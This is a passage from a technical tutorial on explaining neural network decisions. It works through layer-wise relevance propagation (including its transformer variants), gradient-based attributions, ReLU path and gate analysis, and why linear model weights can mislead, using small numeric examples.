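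The scores also depend on the baseline. If the replacement value is 2 instead of 0, then f(2, 1) = 1 and f(3, 2) = 1, so the scores are (1, 1). The second pixel has changed from evidence against to evidence in favour, as it did with integrated gradients.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts by assigning the output unit a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, layer by layer, until all of it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same in every layer, a principle they call conservation.

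Many ways of assigning relevance satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues point out that one could divide a linear classifier's score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's contribution. The total would be right, but every pixel's relevance would have the same sign as the score, and evidence against the class would look like evidence for it. They therefore describe LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy, and propose two rules for neural networks.

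The ε rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input added to the unit's sum. Let zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the activation of unit i multiplied by its weight to unit j, and let zⱼ be the total of these products plus the bias. Then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

In the two-pixel network, with ε close to zero, the output has relevance 2 and passes all of it to h₁, since h₂ added nothing. The sum in h₁ is 3 − 1 = 2, so the first pixel receives 3/2 of the relevance, or 3, and the second receives −1/2 of it, or −1.

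The small number ε keeps the fraction from becoming very large when a unit's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. It also absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 1, a unit whose sum is 2 passes on two thirds of its relevance, while one whose sum is 0.1 passes on only 9%. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) explains that a large ε therefore removes weak or contradictory contributions and leaves a sparser, less noisy map. Biases also absorb relevance. If half of a unit's sum comes from its bias, only half of its relevance reaches the layer below.

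The αβ rule avoids the near-zero denominator by dividing relevance separately among the positive and the negative inputs:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and α + β must equal 1. Samek and colleagues use α = 2 and β = −1. In the example, h₁ has relevance 2. The first pixel is its only positive input and receives 2 × 2 = 4, while the second is its only negative input and receives −1 × 2 = −2. The scores (4, −2) still add up to 2.

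This calculation uses the ε rule for the output layer and the αβ rule below it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the same combination to images of tissue. Using the αβ rule throughout would double the relevance at the output, because the output has no negative inputs to offset the factor of 2. The pixels would then get (8, −4), and their total of 4 would not match the score.

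The two rules can differ much more than they do at (3, 1). The input (30, 28) also gives f = 2, but the ε rule yields (30, −28), two large contributions that almost cancel, while the αβ rule yields (4, −2), the same as at (3, 1). The αβ scores stay moderate but don't show how closely the pixels balanced. They also depend on the choice of constants. With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores at (3, 1) are (2, 0), which leaves out the negative contribution.

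Both rules measure contribution and need only one forward and one backward pass. The table gives the results of all the methods for the input (3, 1), with zero as the baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum | Measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | Sensitivity | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1 | 2 | Contribution | The same |
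| Integrated gradients | 3 | −1 | 2 | Contribution | Usually 20–300 of each pass |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 1 | −1 | 0 | Contribution | One forward pass per pixel, plus one for the original |
| LRP, ε near 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Contribution | One forward and one backward pass |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | Contribution | The same |

### Where the methods agree

In the table, LRP with the ε rule gives the same result as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues prove that this holds for any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided ε is small enough to ignore. Both methods work backwards through the same weights and finish by multiplying by the input. They differ only at the nonlinear steps, where the gradient multiplies by the slope of the function and the ε rule multiplies by the function's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, the slope and this ratio are both 1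 when it is on, because its output equals its input, and both 0 when it is off. The proof does not cover the αβ rule.

Biases need some care. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for networks without biases. The proof by Ancona and colleagues allows them, but only if the denominator zⱼ includes the bias, and not every version of LRP does this. The difference bears on a well-known criticism. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution should depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network is built, and they give two networks that always have the same output but get different LRP scores:

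ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) both outputs are 1. If the denominators leave out the biases, the ε rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. If they include the biases, it gives (3, −1) for both, because it then equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function. But these scores add up to 2 instead of 1, because the rule assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. So for this pair of networks, the ε rule can give scores that add up to the output or scores that don't depend on how the network is built, but not both.

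The equivalence fails for other nonlinear functions, and for some of them the ε rule breaks down too. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, has the value 0.5 at zero. For an input of 0.01, the ratio of its output to its input is about 50, while its slope is 0.25. For an input of −0.01, the ratio is about −50, so a tiny change in the unit's sum can reverse the sign of everything the unit passes back. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has the same problem because its value at zero is about 0.69. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule gave no meaningful attributions for networks with either function. They suspect that the huge ratios concentrate the relevance on a few features. The hyperbolic tangent is safer because it passes through zero. Its ratio is the average slope between zero and the unit's sum, so the ε rule still differs from gradient × input, but the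 ratio never becomes huge.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also matches gradient × input in every ReLU network without biases. Scaling down the whole input by the same factor doesn't change which ReLUs are active, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. With biases, the gradient can change along this line, as it did in the network whose output went flat at x = 1.

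With a baseline of zero, all the contribution methods except the αβ rule also agree on a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), the αβ rule gives (4, −2) and the others give (3, −1).

Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the amount by which the output falls when the whole group is removed. Ancona and colleagues also prove that none of the methods they study can achieve this for every group in a nonlinear model. In the two-pixel network, removing the first pixel lowers the output by 1, removing the second raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. Scores of 1 and −1 would match the individual removals, but they add up to 0 instead of 2 because a single number per pixel can't also account for how the pixels interact.

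### Relevance propagation in transformers

Bach and colleagues designed their rules mainly for layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image models, also contain operations of other kinds. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer then mixes information between tokens:

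A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

O = AV

The network computes the tables Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) from the tokens, and d is the length of each query or key. The attention weights in A determine how much each token takes from every other token's values. The network computes these weights anew for each input, so they are different from the stored weights shown in a weight map. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's numbers to a standard size.

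Gradient × input handles attention and normalisation badly. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient × input credits 2 to the attention weight and another 2 to the value, so it counts the product twice. In a normalisation layer, most of the relevance vanishes. Doubling all of a token's numbers leaves the layer's output almost unchanged, so the scores add up to nearly zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified these two operations as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its solution treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants. This makes both operations linear, so the ordinary rules work again, but no relevance reaches the queries and keys, and the attribution can't show which tokens determined where the model attended.

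Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive separate rules for these operations:

- A product of two quantities gives each of them half the relevance, so the attention weight and the value in the example get 1 each.
- A normalisation layer passes its relevance back unchanged.
- The softmax uses Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′), where R′ is the relevance of its outputs and sᵢ is its i-th output.
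- Linear layers use the ε rule, except in image transformers, where a variant called the γ rule reduces noise.

The softmax rule lets some relevance disappear. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because a softmax with N inputs produces 1/N for each of them even when all the inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. They report that most earlier methods that enforce strict conservation at this step can be numerically unstable. Their own method, AttnLRP, outperformed the alternatives in their deletion tests. It also needs much less computation than occlusion for long texts. Removing one token at a time from a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 forward passes, whereas AttnLRP needs one backward pass and one or two forward passes.

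The same backward pass gives a relevance score for every neuron inside the model, so attributions can be combined with an analysis of the weights. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and it predicted "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was in layer 17. They converted its outgoing weights into scores for words and found that it promotes "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". The attribution identified the neuron as relevant to this prompt, while the weights showed what it does whenever it is active. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sugary treats of the candy store". Because they made both changes at once, the result shows that changing these neurons can steer the model, but not how much the layer 17 neuron had contributed to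 "Arctic".

Later work has found gaps in how LRP was applied to transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) points out that it had ignored positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the text. Some relevance belongs to a token's position, and leaving it out breaks conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the other main component of each layer. A published "LRP" result for a transformer may therefore come from an incomplete version of the method.

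Other work has made LRP easier to apply. Researchers usually had to write a rule for each type of layer, so a new design meant new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead attaches rules to the basic operations that deep learning software already records when it prepares to compute gradients. Its program works backwards through this record and postpones any step that lacks information until that information is available. *MambaLRP* (Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to Mamba models, which process long sequences without a transformer's attention layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) aims to reduce false statements by models that handle images as well as text, using the AttnLRP rules while the model is running.

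LRP for transformers can also be computed as gradient × input with altered derivatives at the nonlinear steps, much as Ancona and colleagues showed for simpler networks. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this for forecasting models in a single backward pass, then averages the absolute scores over many inputs and uses the result in place of the average squared gradient. Using contribution in place of sensitivity is risky when features have different scales, as the two investments did.

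Even with better rules, LRP is not equivalent to removing tokens and measuring the effect. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the mismatch with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time. Some mismatch is expected even without attention layers. In the two-pixel network, the ε rule gives the first pixel 3 and occlusion gives it 1. LRP divides the output using only the gates and activations from the original input, while occlusion runs the network again, so the gates and activations can change.

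## When weight maps and gradients part in a nonlinear network

The weight map and the signed gradient are identical in a linear classifier but usually differ in a ReLU network. The difference is due entirely to the ReLU gates.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

Take a network with one hidden layer. Each ReLU unit in effect multiplies its sum by a gate g, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The class score is therefore

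f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ gⱼ(x) (Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit j, bⱼ is the unit's bias, vⱼ is its weight to the output and c is the output's own bias. Unless some unit's sum is exactly zero, a small enough change to the image leaves every gate as it was. The gates then behave as constants, and the derivative is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ(x) vⱼ

The expanded weight for the same pixel is Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. Subtracting the derivative from it leaves

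Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (1 − gⱼ(x)) vⱼ

which is the sum of the paths through units that are off for this image. Expanded weights count those paths and the gradient does not.

In a deeper network, a path starts at a pixel, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the class score. Ancona and colleagues write the derivative as a sum over all such paths p:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₚ (product of the weights along p) × (product of the gates along p)

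Expanded weights are the same sum with every gate set to 1. Because the gates multiply, a single unit that is off removes every path through it. If half the units in each of four hidden layers are on, only one path in sixteen counts towards the gradient, while the expanded weights include all sixteen. Setting every gate to ½ instead of 1 doesn't help. It multiplies every path by the same factor, so the picture changes only in strength. (The formula covers fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers, but not layers that multiply two computed quantities, as attention does.)

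Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, tested how much the gates matter. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then gave a second network new random weights but took its gates for each image from the trained network, and trained only the new weights. The second network classified 79.7% of test images correctly, against 80.3% for an ordinary network. With gates from an untrained network, accuracy fell to 67.1%. On handwritten digits, gates from an untrained network gave 96.0% accuracy, much closer to the ordinary network's 98.1%.

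Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates hold almost all the useful information. This is somewhat overstated, since a network with random gates and trained weights still classified two thirds of the photographs correctly, and the learned gates come from the first network's weights. But training clearly shapes the gates as well as the path products, and expanded weights omit the gates.

### Paths that cancel

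The two-pixel network, f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), has only four paths.

| Path | Product of weights | Gate at (3, 1) | Gate at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel, through h₁ | 1 | On | Off |
| First pixel, through h₂ | −1 | Off | On |
| Second pixel, through h₁ | −1 | On | Off |
| Second pixel, through h₂ | 1 | Off | On |

Adding all the paths from each pixel gives expanded weights of (0, 0), so the weight map is blank even though f = |x₁ − x₂| depends on both pixels. A network that ignored both pixels would have the same map. Adding only the paths that are on gives the gradient, which is (1, −1) at (3, 1) and (−1, 1) at (1, 3). Its signs flip when the other pixel is brighter, but the weight map doesn't change.

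The zeros in the map correctly show each pixel's average effect on the score. If the first pixel is brighter in half the images and the second in the other half, brightening a pixel has no effect on average. But it does change the score in every image where the pixels differ, and the blank map doesn't show this.

Expanded weights can also have the right pattern but the wrong scale. If the output is instead f = h₁ − h₂, the network computes x₁ − x₂ for every input, so its gradient is (1, −1). The expanded weights are (2, −2), because they count the paths through both hidden units although only one is on at a time. Expanded weights therefore work well when the paths that are off resemble the paths that are on, but the map does not show whether they do.

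*Visualizing Weights* describes the same cancellation in a trained network. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Its inputs are neurons that each detect one arrangement, so fine texture on a given side excites some of them and inhibits others. A neuron two layers before the boundary detector can strongly influence these intermediate neurons, but in the expanded weights its positive and negative effects on the boundary detector cancel. Fine texture therefore appears not to affect the boundary detector, even though the detector responds to the edges of fine texture.

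The article suggests several ways around the problem, all of which take the input into account. A researcher can compute the gradient between the two neurons for a particular example, look for the largest gradient that any input could produce, or summarize the gradients from many examples as a few typical cases.

### What a first-layer map leaves out

Maps of single hidden units avoid this cancellation because they don't add paths together. In the two-pixel network, the map of h₁ is (1, −1) and the map of h₂ is (−1, 1), so a reader can see that both pixels matter. But these maps show only the first step of each path.

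One difference is that the strength of a unit's map is arbitrary. Scaling up the unit's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor changes the map but no output, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive number a. The gradient also stays the same, because az is positive exactly when z is, so no gate changes, and the two factors cancel along each path. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) explain in *Path-conditioned training* that the same holds for any combination of such changes, and that networks with identical outputs can learn very differently from then on if their weights have different scales. The strength of a unit's map therefore reflects how the network started and how it was trained, as well as what it computes. A simple fix for networks with one hidden layer is to multiply each unit's map by the size of its output weight before drawing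 it.

Another problem is that some weights may never have been trained. Each training update to wᵢⱼ is proportional to xᵢ, the brightness of its pixel. If the pixel is black in every training image, the update is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. The map shows these untrained weights as speckle, which reflects nothing the network has learned.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) covers the general case for a network with one hidden layer of trained weights. If some weighted combination of pixels, called a direction, is zero in every training image, the weights keep their random initial values along that direction. This leftover randomness can spread over the whole map, not just the corners, even if every pixel is bright in some images. Real images come close to this condition.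 In the MNIST digits, for example, 153 directions out of 784 account for 95% of the variation. Leftover initial weights may partly explain why the patterns that 3Blue1Brown drew looked almost random.

Weight decay (L2 regularisation) removes leftover initial values by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. After T steps, a weight that gets no other updates has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ times its initial value, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. If ηλ is 0.00001, about 90% of the initial weight remains after 10,000 steps, and less than 0.01% after a million.

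The gradient contains the same leftover weights, so a saliency map can show the same speckle. The speckle correctly shows sensitivity, because a mark in an unused corner would change the score. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the unused directions far outnumber the hidden units, a small change along them can reverse the network's answer. But an always-black corner contributes nothing to the score of any ordinary image, and gradient × input gives it zero because its pixel values are zero.

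The amount of speckle in a weight map depends on choices that have little to do with the task. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) shows first-layer maps of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, for the MNIST digits. The maps of the basic version looked like noise with a standard range of initial weights, but showed faint outlines of digits when the initial weights were very close to zero. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, can also change the map. In a pruned digit classifier from *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (2024), the weights were smallest on average in the corners, where people rarely write. Pixels that didn't help the network can therefore look either speckled or pale.

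The tutorial *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, from the software library scikit-learn, suggests that unstructured weights may mean some "were not used at all". It also says that longer training would make its maps look much smoother. A rough map does not have to mean a poor classifier, since the example stops after eight passes through the training images to save time, and the network already classifies 95.3% of test images correctly by then.

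A first-layer map also doesn't show whether later layers use the unit. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, removing it leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes. Its incoming weights could still form a clear picture of a 3. The map also leaves out the unit's bias, which can make the unit useless. With pixels between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2) is always zero, but it has the same map as h₁.

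Useless units occur in practice. *DeepTracker* (2018), a tool for watching a convolutional network as it trains, displayed statistics of each filter's weights as colours. Experts who used it noticed that two of the 64 first-layer filters stayed the same deep blue throughout. Switching both off had no effect on the network's overall performance, whereas switching off other randomly chosen filters from the same layer added a few thousand errors. The experts suspected from the colours that the two filters were useless, but they had to run the altered network to confirm it.

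### Weights combined with gates

A defender of weight maps can reply that these faults come from leaving out the gates and the later layers, and that both are available once the network has processed an image. Remove every unit that is off, treat the rest as linear, and multiply the remaining weights together:

W(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) W_{L−1} … D₁(x) W₁

Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the L layers, and each D(x) is a matrix with one layer's gates on its diagonal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, show how to include the other common parts of an image classifier. Max-pooling, for example, keeps the largest value in each group, so for a given image it is a matrix of ones and zeros that selects the winners. The result is an exact formula for the network's output on that image:

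f(x) = W(x)·x + b(x)

For the input (3, 1), this procedure removes h₂ from the two-pixel network and leaves x₁ − x₂. The resulting map, (1, −1), is exact for every input whose first pixel is brighter than its second.

The reply is correct, but the map it produces is the gradient. Multiplying the matrices adds up the paths whose gates are all on, which is the path formula for the derivative. Li and colleagues state this equality themselves for ReLU networks. Grabska-Barwińska notes that the effective weights therefore have to be computed separately for every image, for example by backpropagation. The resulting map is exact, but it is no longer a weight map, because a weight map can be computed without an input.

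In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) defines a "knowledge matrix" by multiplying each column of W(x) by the value of its pixel and adding a column for the biases, so that each row adds up to a class score. He proves that, for a ReLU network and almost any image, this matrix depends only on the function the network computes near the image. Rescaling or reordering units therefore does not change it, and two networks of different design have the same matrix if they give the same scores for all images near that one.

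This also means that someone with access only to the class scores, and not the weights, could compute the matrix by changing each pixel slightly and recording how the scores change. Armenta does not claim that the matrix is a better explanation than other attributions. Its columns for black pixels are always zero, so it misses any influence those pixels have.

The weights can break the total down by path. The gradient gives the sum over all the paths that are on, but doesn't show which hidden units those paths pass through. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds a separate linear model for each chosen set of paths, which applies only when all the units on those paths are on. For a photograph of a fox, one set relied on the animal's eyes and another on its ear. Rescaling doesn't change this kind of breakdown, because the breakdown uses products of weights along whole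 paths. Choosing which paths to use is difficult because there are so many. Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, at around 10⁵³.

For smooth activation functions, the map for one image again differs from the gradient. Li and colleagues replace each such function with the ratio of the unit's output to its sum, the same ratio that the ε rule of layer-wise relevance propagation uses. The formula still gives the exact score, but the ratio differs from the function's slope. For a hyperbolic tangent unit with a sum of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07. A network of such units therefore has two linear maps for the same image, one that accounts for the current output and one that predicts the effect of small changes.

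### What the biases add

A linear classifier has one bias per class, and it is the same for every image. In a deep network, the bias of each hidden unit reaches the output along paths of its own, through gates that the image sets. So b(x) varies from image to image as well. The one-input network from the discussion of integrated gradients, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows how:

| Input | Gate | Output | Part from the input | Part from the biases |
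|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | On | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At 0.5, the two biases cancel and the input accounts for the whole output. At 2, the gate is off, so the gradient is zero and the output comes entirely from the remaining bias.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use a function of this kind to argue that an explanation should score the biases separately. Each bias's score is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it, and these scores, together with gradient × input, add up exactly to the output. A map of the pixels alone can't hold all of this information, because even a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, while the map has only D values.

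They prove that no method that gives one number per pixel can, in general, meet two conditions: the map stays the same wherever the same linear formula applies, and someone who has the image can recover the output from the map. The gradient meets the first condition but not the second. Integrated gradients accounts for the output relative to a baseline, but its scores can change within a linear region. In one of their examples, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The higher score goes to x₁ at the first point and x₂ at the second, although the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at both.

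The biases can make up a large part of the score. Li and colleagues tested how well each term of the formula classifies images on its own, including on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network and images | Whole network | W(x)·x alone | b(x) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet300, MNIST digits | 98.2% | 97.9% | 18.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

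The pixel term is nearly enough for the small digit network but close to useless by itself for the larger networks. The convolutional layers of these larger networks have no biases, and b(x) comes mostly from batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each channel by constants that stay fixed after training. Since the constants are the same for every image, b(x) can differ between an image of a cat and one of a lorry only through the gates. This fits Lakshminarayanan and Singh's finding that the gates carry much of what a network has learned.

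The figures show that an exact map of W(x)·x can leave out most of what separates one class from another. They don't show that the pixels hardly matter, because the gates respond to the pixels and the split between the two terms depends on which brightness counts as zero, which is again a choice of baseline. If a program codes average grey, rather than black, as 0 and adjusts the first layer's biases to match, every score and gradient stays the same, but part of W(x)·x moves into b(x). Li and colleagues suggest training networks without batch normalisation to make the pixel term more informative.

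Srinivas and Fleuret instead include the biases in the heat map. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, so the bias's contributions form a map that can be laid over the image. In VGG-16, another image classifier, no single hidden layer's map outlined the object satisfactorily, but combining all of them with gradient × input did. To make this combined map, called FullGrad, they take absolute values and rescale each map before adding them. The original contributions add up to the network's output, but the values in the finished heat map no longer do.

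## Why even a linear model's weights can mislead

A linear classifier has no gates, so its weight map is also its gradient for every example. People can still misread the map. Training sets each weight according to what it adds to the whole sum, so an input that contains no information about the answer can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this argument for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Researchers train linear classifiers to use brain recordings to distinguish two mental states, then draw the weights on a picture of the brain. Many readers assume that the strongly coloured areas are where brain activity differs between the two states. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue.

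### Weights that cancel noise

The paper's simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the brain signal of interest, s, together with a much stronger heartbeat, d. The second records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A weight map would show both channels at equal strength, although the second contains none of the signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it carries no information about the answer but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. But normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

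The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In the 2013 paper's main example, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. The noise around these averages has the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The numbers 1.02 and 0.15 are the noise variances of the two channels. The −0.30 means that when noise pushes channel 1 down, it tends to push channel 2 up. For data of this kind, the best classifier is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ = (3, 0) is the difference between the class averages. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

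Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

The weight vector is proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1. This is because adding k times channel 2 to channel 1 keeps the gap between the class averages at 3 for any k, but makes the noise variance 1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k², which is smallest at k = 2.

| Score | Gap between class averages | Noise variance | Correlation with the class | Errors |
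|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 50% |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 3 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

(The correlations are the paper's, from a simulated sample, and the 0.04 is due to chance. The error rates follow from the formulas if both conditions are equally common.)

The weight on channel 2 depends entirely on the noise. If the covariance were +0.30 instead of −0.30, the best weights would be (1, −2), and channel 2 would change from red to blue on the map even though the difference between the conditions stayed the same. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows geometrically that when the direction of the noise rotates, the weights rotate too, even if the signal stays fixed.

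Part of the effect comes from units, since channel 2 has a much smaller spread than channel 1. When both channels are rescaled to the same spread, channel 2's weight is only 43% of channel 1's. With one informative and one uninformative channel, this ratio always equals the size of the correlation between them, so the uninformative channel can't get the larger weight, but it can when there are more channels. Suppose ten channels each record s + d plus a little independent noise, and an eleventh records only d. To cancel the heartbeat, the eleventh channel's weight must be as large as the other ten combined.

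Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression, another linear classifier, gave large negative weights to the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable over 100 simulated datasets that they would have passed a significance test. The correlation between the weights and the true signal pattern was 0.44. Penalties on large weights raised it to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but the false patch in the upper right remained. A penalty that sets most weights to zero makes the map simpler, but the remaining weights may still cancel noise.

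### Activation patterns

The remedy in the 2013 paper is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal that the classifier extracts. For a classifier with a single score ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, with both classes together. Each entry is the covariance of one channel with the score, divided by the score's variance. In the two-channel example, the difference between the conditions adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1, so Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. Multiplying by the weights (1, 2) gives

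Channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

Channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The score's variance is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), and channel 2 no longer appears in the map. In the 64-channel simulation, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true patterns.

The method assumes that each channel is a multiple of the extracted signal plus noise, and that this noise is uncorrelated with the signal. It also depends on a good classifier, because if some heartbeat remains in the score, the channels that record the heartbeat will appear in the pattern too. Weights can stand in for patterns when the channels are uncorrelated with each other, because each pattern value is then the weight times the channel's variance, up to a common factor. Haufe and colleagues say that this is rare in brain data, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually correlated as well.

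Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, consider the remedy theoretically sound but hard to apply, because brain studies have too few samples to estimate the covariance matrix well. This objection is weaker for a single score, because computing the pattern requires only the covariance of each channel with the score, not the covariance of every pair of channels. But a classifier trained on few samples will still have a noisy score, which will make its pattern noisy too.

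A more serious limitation is that the pattern may reveal little about the model. Haufe and colleagues show that for linear discriminant analysis and ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the class label, which anyone could compute from the data without training a classifier. The pattern can also highlight inputs that the model ignores. If a third channel duplicates channel 1 but has a weight of zero, its pattern value is 1, the same as channel 1's.

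### What the model uses and where the information lies

A weight of 2 on channel 2 is misleading about where the information lies in the data, because channel 2 on its own does not differ between the conditions. But the weight correctly shows that the model uses channel 2. Raising channel 2's reading by 0.1, with channel 1 unchanged, raises the score by 0.2. Without channel 2, even the best classifier would make almost seven times as many errors.

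An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, makes the difference clearer. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the formula

G = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 is average for a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate, and also for a diabetic patient who ate none. With the example's noise level and a 15% rate of diabetes, the probability of diabetes at this reading is 99.8% if the patient ate nothing and under 0.01% if the patient ate 100 units. The best model therefore gives carbohydrates a negative weight. As an account of the prediction this is correct, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. It would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast protects people from diabetes.

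Whether a model "uses" an input depends on what is changed. In the heartbeat example, the score x₁ − x₂ stays the same when the patient's heart beats harder, because both channels change by the same amount, but it changes if someone edits only the recorded value of channel 2. *Explainable AI needs formalization* applies this to hiring, where a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't by itself show how the model uses that attribute. The model may be treating it as a sign of good work, or it may be removing the attribute's influence on another input, which makes the output less dependent on sex.

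Someone who uses a heat map to learn why a model gave an answer usually wants to know what the model used, and a linear model's weights are relevant evidence for that. A neuroscientist looking for the source of a brain signal wants to know where the information lies, and should use the pattern. But readers often ask about the model and then draw a conclusion about the data. For example, a radiologist who sees colour on healthy tissue may decide that the model mistakes this tissue for cancer, when the model may be using it only to correct for the brightness of the scan.

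### A test with real brain noise

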